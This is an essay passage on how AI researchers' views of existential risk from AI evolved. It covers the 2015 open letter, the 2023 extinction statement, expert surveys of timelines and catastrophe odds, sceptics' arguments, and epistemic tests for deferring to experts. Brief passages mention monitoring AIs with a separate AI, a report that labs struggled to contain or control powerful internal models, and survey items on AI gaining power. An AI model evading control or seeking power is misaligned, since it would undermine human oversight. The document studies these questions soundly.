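Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by a university press in 2014, brought together the arguments of Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the book's impact to its clear explanation of why superintelligent AI could have very bad consequences and why people should start work well in advance. They stress that Bostrom never claimed such a machine was close. Researchers therefore could not rebut him just by saying that human-level AI was a long way off.

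Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI, nevertheless gave roughly that answer in a December 2014 article, arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. A Less Wrong reader summarized his argument as the claim that human-level AI would not arrive any time soon. The reader also pointed out that in 1994 Etzioni had co-written one of the most-read mainstream papers on AI safety. In it, he and Daniel Weld argued that society would reject autonomous software agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Etzioni objected only to the fear that AI would end humanity, not to safety as a research subject.

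Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 blog post, describes how the usual response to concerns about AI risk had changed. At first people said they would listen when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced concern, the response became that real AI researchers weren't worried, as Popular Science told its readers. The post lists AI researchers who were worried, including David McAllester of the AAAI panel. The list disproves the claim that no real researcher was worried, but it doesn't show how common the worry was.

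Horvitz's hundred-year study, which Stanford accepted in June 2014, made the subject part of the agenda at another respected institution, but it did not endorse the fear of losing control of AI. Loss of control was one of 18 topics in the founding memo, and Horvitz expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work, in hospitals for example, to keep outweighing the concerns some people had voiced. He also wanted the study to examine whether premature anxiety about losing control might slow or stop valuable research.

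### What 8,000 people signed

The conference that led GiveWell to pause its investigation took place in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence* records that the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) organised it and that Jaan Tallinn paid for it. It was private, so researchers could discuss the subject without reporters present.

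The open letter followed on 11 January with more than 70 signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included the presidents or founders of several leading AI institutions, among them all three founders of DeepMind. By the time AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, including many AAAI Fellows. The total later passed 8,000. The magazine lists ten authors (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), with the AAAI panel's two chairs third and fourth. But their names match the first ten prominent signatories in order, so the list probably doesn't show who drafted the letter.

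The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs and contains no reference to superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The signatories ask for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and their strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They present the AAAI panel as an earlier effort in the same spirit. Hardly any AI researcher could object to this, which explains why so many people signed and why their signatures are hard to interpret.

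*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the longer document behind the letter, connects ordinary engineering to the more distant worry. It begins with jobs, self-driving cars, privacy and weapons. Its example of a badly specified goal, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will endlessly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. This is the same mistake as in Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine, but a researcher could quickly build and test the vacuum cleaner.

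Russell and colleagues argue that few researchers would say with great confidence that there is a negligible chance of building machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. If the chance isn't negligible, they argue, it justifies a modest investment in research on such machines, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. To caution against overconfidence, they recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The comparison with insurance is imperfect, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody had such records for AI. Still, researchers could now support the work without believing that the danger was likely, on grounds that no earlier argument had offered so plainly.

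Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, signed the 2015 letter alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two other best-known pioneers of deep learning. In 2023 LeCun put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Hinton and Bengio were warning of extinction, but someone with either view could have signed the letter honestly.

### Machines that could see

At about the same time, Bart Selman said the main reason for the change in mood was that machine perception had begun to work. He explained that for fifty years, researchers had built programs that planned, searched and reasoned on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing did. Even Stanley, the robot car that won DARPA's desert race in 2005, drove around "blind", as he put it. Once a program could turn camera images into a usable description, researchers could connect decades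 of earlier work on planning and reasoning to the real world.

He also pointed to unprecedented commercial investment and to large collections of human-labelled data. He expected combining perception, learning and planning to make a major difference, though he listed common sense as an open problem. For example, someone who hears that a large ball crashed through a table because "it was made of Styrofoam" knows at once that "it" means the table. Programs could not reliably work this out in 2015, but ordinary chatbots could within a decade.

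Selman's reasons all concern how soon capable machines might arrive, not whether they would be more dangerous than the AAAI panel had supposed. He reported that more researchers saw human-level AI approaching but had no consensus on what to do about it. He suggested building in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI to monitor it. The panel had already asked for better verification in 2009, so the proposed remedy had changed less than the sense of urgency.

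### The panel's members after 2009

Eight of the panel's 25 members are among the letter's prominent signatories: Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. Mackworth had co-written the textbook that treated robot rebellion as a fear in the "collective subconscious". Their signatures are weak evidence that they had changed their minds, since Etzioni signed about a month after publishing his article against alarm.

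Some members later went further. Horvitz signed the 2023 statement on extinction described below. Sheila McIlraith joined Bengio, Hinton and many others in writing a 2024 article in Science on managing extreme risks from AI.

Other researchers remained unconvinced. In 2015 Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the first report of Horvitz's hundred-year study, from a panel chaired by Peter Stone, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The word "imminent" did not rule out long-term risk, just as "no high urgency" had not in 2009. Some scientists outside the field were harsher. In January 2017 a group of independent advisers to the US Department of Defense called the supposed existential threats "uninformed" at best, according to a news item reposted on Slashdot as *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon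 That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

In March 2025 AAAI (2025) published the report of another presidential panel, on the future of AI research. Seven members of the 2009 panel served again: Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Mackworth, Selman, Stone and Milind Tambe. This time the society's president, Francesca Rossi, also chose people who had argued publicly about the danger, including Russell, who was worried about it, and Rodney Brooks, who was sceptical. Bengio contributed to the chapter on artificial general intelligence. The organisers also surveyed AAAI's community, which the 2009 panel had not done.

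### Extinction by name

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they kept it short because people can find it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and they wanted everyone to know how many experts shared that concern. Nine years earlier, Russell had given GiveWell a similar explanation for his colleagues' silence.

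The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Norvig and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shane Legg, who had been worried since at least 2011, signed too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed.

Nobody could have signed this statement with only self-driving cars in mind, so it is much better evidence of concern than the 2015 letter. However, it gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 in 1,000 could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 1 in 3. It covers extinction through deliberate misuse, such as an engineered virus, as well as through loss of control, so a signature doesn't show which of these worried the signer. Like any petition, it counts only those who agree. By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was collecting signatures for a ban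 on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. More than 130,000 people signed, but anyone could, so the total is weak evidence of what researchers think.

### Support for safety research

Surveys give a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought. The most useful are three that Katja Grace and colleagues ran with nearly identical questions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. A different team asked some similar questions in 2019. In the table, a dash means there is no comparable figure.

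| Question | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2061 | 2060 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of it | 2025 | – | 2029 | 2027 |
| Society should give safety research more priority | 48% | – | slightly under 70% | 70% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | – | 41–60% | 41–60% |
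| Median chance of AI vastly better than people within two years of human level | 10% | – | 10% | 10% |

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in 2016, 48% of survey respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority and 12% wanted it to have less. By 2023, 70% wanted more. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the 2022 survey, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the public began to argue about AI.

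The 70% figure, however, is based on a broad definition of safety research, which included making programs easier to interpret and, in one version of the question, reducing bias. Grace and colleagues also summarised Russell's argument that advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, then asked about that problem in particular. About 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers had accepted that the work mattered but still held a version of the old belief that it could wait.

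### When researchers expected human-level AI

Disagreements about when superintelligence would arrive repeatedly turned into disagreements about how dangerous it would be. In March 2016 AAAI sent 193 of its Fellows, a group of senior researchers, a single question on Etzioni's behalf. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never.

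Etzioni reported the poll in MIT Technology Review as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat, because he regarded 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell replied that he had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll. They said Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied to Müller and Bostrom had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or higher.

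Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could show. It was rather good evidence about dates, with a 41% response rate from much the same kind of people as the AAAI panel. Etzioni replied that claims about risk need data, apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

Grace and colleagues asked about a lower bar than Bostrom's, machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) through each person's three points, showing the probability of arrival by year *t*, and then averaged the curves:

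$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. It moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, it moved by thirteen years, to 2047.

These dates fit poorly with Selman's report that many colleagues had begun to see human-level AI approaching by 2015. Perhaps they had already changed their minds before the first survey in 2016, or perhaps he was describing the people he knew. The average date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, despite progress in deep learning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the combined date of 49 people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved later, from 2062 to 2076. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the average date became much earlier. Most researchers seem to have revised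 their expectations only after they had seen a machine that could hold a conversation.

A single date from these surveys deserves little trust, because the answers depend on how the question is worded. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet when Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when every *occupation* would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. In 2023, people who named a year for each probability expected human-level AI in about 17 years, while people who named a probability for each year expected it in about 34. The change between the surveys is more reliable than either date, because the researchers used the same mix of wordings in 2022 and 2023. Even the 34-year estimate was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

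Another reason for caution is that forecasters have often placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this a moving horizon and warns that the data behind it are limited. The 2047 date fits the pattern, which sceptics often take to mean that researchers are too optimistic.

Researchers also seem to expect AI to solve major mathematical problems sooner than they once did. In 2023 they thought it would take about 27 years before AI had a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 30%. The comparison is rough,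 because substantially helping is easier than solving a problem and the two groups of experts differ.

Murphy and colleagues run their panel for the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers every month, together with "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. In spring 2026 it asked about AI that beats at least 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median date. That date assumes that such AI will exist before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Leaving out the other 20% makes the date too early:

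$$0.8\times 50\%=40\%\ \text{by 2050},\qquad 0.8\times 75\%=60\%\ \text{by 2065}$$

An even chance therefore falls in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. It also can't show whether AI researchers have changed their forecasts again since 2023, because the panel includes many people from other fields and the question differs from Grace's.

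The same panel also shows that people can keep revising their views in small steps. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. In the spring survey, experts also predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

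### How likely researchers thought a catastrophe

Slate Star Codex pointed out when discussing the 2016 survey that expected dates and expected danger are separate matters, and later results support this. The expected date moved by thirteen years, while the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

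The 9% is almost the same as the 8% that the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given a decade earlier, on a similar scale of five outcomes. Opinion on the speed of improvement was just as steady. In all three of Grace's surveys, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The AAAI panel, however, had expressed "overall skepticism" about such an explosion in 2009. The surveys don't show whether researchers changed their minds in the few years before anyone measured their opinion, the panel was more sceptical than the field, or most sceptics don't answer such surveys.

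The 5% estimate was unchanged in 2023, but it became more pressing for donors. Respondents gave it on the assumption that human-level AI will exist at some point, and they now expected that to happen much sooner.

How far to trust the 5% is another matter. Grace and colleagues put one of three questions about extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human power, to different groups at random. The median chance that "future AI advances" would cause it was 5%. The median chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it was 10%. The second number should not be the larger, because every catastrophe of the second kind is also one of the first:

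$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control over AI})\le P(\text{extinction through AI})$$

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the smaller group had 661 people. More likely, the mention of losing control brought a vivid scenario to mind and raised the answers. The same happened in 2022.

Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. When the questioners first showed them examples of very unlikely events with their odds, the estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. This result supports Alexander Berger's suspicion that people seldom give very low probabilities in surveys. The effect may be weaker in AI researchers, who are more used to small probabilities than most graduates, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a large sample of them.

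Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If everyone else would have answered zero, the mean would fall from 9% to about 1.4%, the lowest possible value after correcting for self-selection.

Other answers from 2023 show that many respondents remained closer to the AAAI panel's view than the headline figures suggest. More than half thought that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents were also asked about eleven traits that some advanced systems might have by 2043. The only one they considered less likely than not was taking actions to gain power, the trait on which Omohundro's argument depends.

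In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 survey for human researchers' answers, which it compared with those of 241 AI models. The newer studies of people cover different groups and different disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this before 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it advances so quickly that machines match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by then.

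Estimates are much higher for smaller disasters. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In a Delphi study, where experts answer in several rounds, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a donor who read only that experts expect an AI catastrophe within five years would badly misunderstand them.

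### Do sceptics know the argument?

In 2009 nobody could tell whether researchers who weren't worried about long-term risk had rejected the arguments for it or had never heard them. Severin Field tried to find out with a survey, published in 2025 as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 usable responses.

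Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Omohundro's drives. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and among academics the figure was 70%. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents were divided on the risks themselves. About 43% thought they were generally overstated, 42% thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field describes two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had argued over much the same distinction in 2012.

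The respondents who knew the safety literature least were also the least worried. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. This is plausible, but his data support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About ten respondents were professional safety researchers, many recruited through the fellowship that paid for the survey. They knew the vocabulary because they were worried enough to choose that career, and a group that size could produce much of the correlation.

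Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read a short passage by Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy or the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, one from a news article that did not mention the danger. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This was a weak test, since the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got that far. Still, if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's summary should have made some visible difference.

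Some sceptics gave specific reasons in their comments. One complained that the passage extrapolated trends as naively as Kurzweil had. Another objected that it ignored the possibility of a plateau. A third, asked about common misconceptions, argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate and that language models have no motives of their own. These reasoned objections resemble what Hawkins and McDermott had written more than a decade before.

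### The sceptics' case in 2026

In AAAI's 2025 community survey, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a fifth were students. At first, the result seems to show that AGI is still too distant to worry about. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* also quotes the survey's finding that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

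Doubts about scaling are weak evidence that AI is safe, though, because a researcher can think both that the present method will fail and that its successor will be hard to control. Russell, who is among the AI researchers most worried about risk, criticised the "vast investments in scaling" when New Scientist asked him about the survey, according to TechSpot. Sceptics who argue that human-level AI is far off also have to explain why researchers' expected date for it moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

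A more careful sceptical argument doesn't depend on powerful AI being far away. Companies release new systems every few months, each somewhat more capable than the last, so people have many chances to notice faults before any one system is capable of causing a global disaster. People also respond to the faults. In 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld a model called Mythos from general release, and in June the American government suspended foreigners' access to two later Anthropic models. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave low probabilities because they expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules long before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Brooks had argued that engineers fix problems as they go, and this version adds governments and has some support from recent events.

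Such a sceptic can add that the other side's estimates are too unreliable to justify ranking AI above nuclear war, since they double when the question mentions control and might shrink a great deal if the questioner first gave examples of very low probabilities. People worried about AI can answer that unreliable estimates could just as easily be too low. They have a better answer to the claim that AI is only a tool, because companies now sell systems that carry out hours of work on their own.

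Gradual correction works only while people can still restrain the system they are correcting. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Axios also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have had difficulty containing or controlling them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

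## When an outsider should defer to a field

A donor in 2009 faced a sceptical panel, a small group of worried outsiders and a field whose members mostly kept quiet. Most donors could not settle the technical questions themselves, so they had to decide whom to trust and how far. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had already asked, in *Experts* (2001), how a novice can have good reason to believe one expert over another. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with them, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

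### Goldman's tests in 2009

A novice learns least from arguments that rest on *esoteric* statements, Goldman's term for claims that only a specialist can check. Most of the evidence that human-level AI was far off was esoteric, such as how hard it is to make a robot recognise a chair. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot depends much less on such claims, and a careful reader with no training could follow it and look for gaps. The donor therefore needed AI researchers more to estimate when human-level AI would arrive than to judge whether it would be dangerous.

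Following an argument is easier than knowing how an expert would object to it, so Goldman suggests an indirect test. If one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answers back, a listener who can't judge the answers still has some reason to think that side knows more. Yudkowsky answered several objections in his chapter, while the chairs of the AAAI panel published no reply to any of the advocates' arguments. But most AI researchers had never joined the debate, so the lack of replies is weak evidence that the advocates knew more.

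Agreement among many experts is worth less when they get their opinions from one another. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let *H* be the claim that long-term risk is negligible, let *X* mean that one researcher believes it, and let *Y* mean that a second does too. The weight of their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

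If the second researcher would follow the first just as readily when *H* is false, the last fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. Suppose each researcher is three times as likely to believe *H* when it is true as when it is false. If both believe *H* and judged independently, their agreement multiplies the odds on *H* by nine, but if the second simply followed the first, it multiplies them by only three. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general.

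The panel's 25 members had talked to each other for months, so a donor could not treat their views as 25 independent opinions. They may still have examined each other's reasons critically, which Goldman accepts as a form of independence, but an outsider cannot tell from the interim report whether they did. The same caution applies to the Singularity Institute's supporters, many of whom had learned the argument from Yudkowsky.

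Credentials show that someone has mastered a field's methods and accepted facts. The panel had excellent credentials, but they were in building AI. Goldman also separates a subject's main questions from secondary questions about what arguments exist and how people have answered the main questions. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. On AI risk, the people who best fitted that description in 2009 were writers such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, neither of whom sat on the panel.

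Experts' interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. AI researchers had some interest in keeping the public calm, because fear could threaten their funding. But the Singularity Institute depended on donations from people worried about AI, so this test gave a donor no clear reason to prefer either side.

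Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right earns the trust of people who can't do the calculation. AI researchers had a similar record of building things that worked, since spectators could watch their cars drive around the mock town in 2007. Their record of predicting human-level AI consisted largely of missed dates. Neither side had any record on the danger from very capable machines, because no such machine existed.

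### Skill that comes from feedback

In September 2009, a month after the interim report, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a joint account of when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters who made good snap decisions. They agreed that the environment must contain reliable cues and that the expert must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Experienced nurses on a ward for newborns meet both conditions, and some can detect a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Neither condition holds for long-term political forecasting, and when the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' predictions over many years, they did no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

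Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that how well experts perform depends on the task as well as the person. His review found skill among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good with unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe most professions have it.

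Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, condense this research into ten pairs of conditions and apply them to forecasts of AI. Five of the ten, applied to three things people wanted from AI researchers in 2009, give roughly this picture:

| Condition that favours skill | Building a program | Dating human-level AI | Judging loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Often within a day | After decades | None yet |
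| Repetition | Constant | Rare | None |
| Experts agree on what to look at | Mostly | Hardly | Hardly |
| Problem splits into parts | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Objective analysis | Tests and benchmarks | Some trends, such as computer speed | Informal arguments only |

A researcher with twenty years in robotics might therefore judge next year's robots very well but have no special skill at predicting whether a machine built in 2050 would accept correction. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals often can't tell where their own skill ends, and that feeling confident is a poor guide to accuracy. The "overall comfort" that Horvitz and Selman reported was such a feeling, and without supporting reasons it was weak evidence about danger.

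Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, however. A researcher's explicit argument should be judged on its merits, whatever feedback he or she has had. The conditions also apply equally to the advocates. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no more feedback about superintelligent machines than the panel did, and much less experience of building ordinary ones. A donor who stopped trusting the panel on danger because it lacked feedback had no grounds for trusting its critics instead.

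### Forecasts and a misread spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala also examined 95 predictions that implied a date for human-level AI, taken from a database of 257 predictions about AI. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Their best-known conclusion was that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, which would have been a strong reason to ignore AI researchers on timing.

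That conclusion came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

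Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Of the predictions by AI researchers, 27% placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 54% and 8% for people in the AGI community, and 13% and 50% for people in none of the named groups. The data are sparse, and they show that the groups differ but not which is most accurate. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, AI Impacts guesses that such forecasts are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative. It finds some bias towards early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and to publish their forecasts. If so, researchers who called human-level AI distant were going against their profession's usual bias, which counts in the panel's favour.

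The argument about feedback still holds after the correction, as does Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long a known amount of work (grind) will take, but they are bad at predicting when somebody will have a new idea (insight). Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Its age suggested that nobody was about to prove it. If human-level AI also needed insights, nobody in 2009 could have worked out from decades of disappointment how many decades were left.

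A donor could therefore take the field's view of timing seriously while allowing that it could be much too early or much too late. Before deferring to the field on danger, the donor had to find out whether it had a considered view.

### Silence and whether anyone has looked

An illustrative calculation shows why. The numbers are invented. Suppose that experts who have examined a warning endorse it 70% of the time if the risk is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Experts who have not examined it say nothing. Let *e* be the chance that the field has looked, *R* a real risk and *S* silence. Then

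$$P(S\mid R)=0.3e+(1-e),\qquad P(S\mid \text{not }R)=0.9e+(1-e)$$

Now take a donor who starts with a 20% chance that the risk is real and hears no endorsement. If the field has very probably looked, so that *e* is 90%, the two chances of silence are 0.37 and 0.91, and the donor's estimate falls by more than half:

$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{0.2\times 0.37}{0.2\times 0.37+0.8\times 0.91}=\frac{0.074}{0.802}\approx 9\%$$

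If *e* is only 10%, silence is nearly certain either way, with chances of 0.93 and 0.99, and the estimate hardly moves:

$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{0.2\times 0.93}{0.2\times 0.93+0.8\times 0.99}=\frac{0.186}{0.978}\approx 19\%$$

The experts are equally competent and equally silent in both cases. Their silence can halve a donor's estimate or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how much they have engaged with the question, so a donor has to check engagement before drawing any conclusion. Karnofsky's inference from missing endorsements required a high value of *e*, and he later decided that no field had the relevant expertise.

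A defender of his inference could object that *e* should depend on *R*, since real dangers attract attention. If the field has a 50% chance of having looked when the risk is real and a 10% chance when it is not, silence lowers the estimate to about 14%. The objection is fair for risks that cause visible harm as they develop, as a disease does, but researchers have much less reason to look for a danger from machines that nobody has built yet.

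The AAAI panel's view is harder to weigh, because its members had engaged with the question more than the rest of the field. They had reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion and stated a view. But an expert who has barely looked at a question can also answer "unlikely" when asked, and that answer gives an outsider no more reason to defer than silence would.

For a long time, neither side engaged much with the arguments. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, present an interview with an Oxford researcher who supported work on AI safety but thought the standard arguments for it had received too little scrutiny. They note that very few sceptical experts had written a point-by-point rebuttal. Garfinkel had therefore probably examined the arguments as carefully as almost anyone.

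Garfinkel's findings suggest what an engaged sceptic might have told a donor in 2009. One common argument is that most possible goals would lead a very capable machine to do harm, so the machines people build will probably do harm. Garfinkel replies that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open. With 100 windows there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of open and shut, and only one has every window shut, yet aeroplanes fly that way because engineers don't pick designs at random. This is a good objection to arguments that count possible goals, but a weaker one to Omohundro's, which concerns what a machine does once it has an open-ended goal. Garfinkel still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, so an expert can examine the case closely, reject much of it and still leave a donor with a reason to give.

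### The case for deferring

The best argument for deference requires only that experts judge better than the outsider, not that they judge very well. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should almost always give their own view no more weight than any one equally able person's, and should give experts' views far more. Lewis imagines two equally good judges who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. One puts the chance at 80%, the other at 40%. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, and so should both judges, because each is equally likely to be the one who is mistaken.

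A donor's judgment is less reliable than the experts'. Lewis compares consulting one's own opinion alongside theirs to checking a sundial next to an atomic clock. Even if the experts are biased and have a poor record, a critic still has to answer the question "How are you better?" A donor could not answer it by complaining that AI researchers had no feedback about superintelligence, because the donor had none either.

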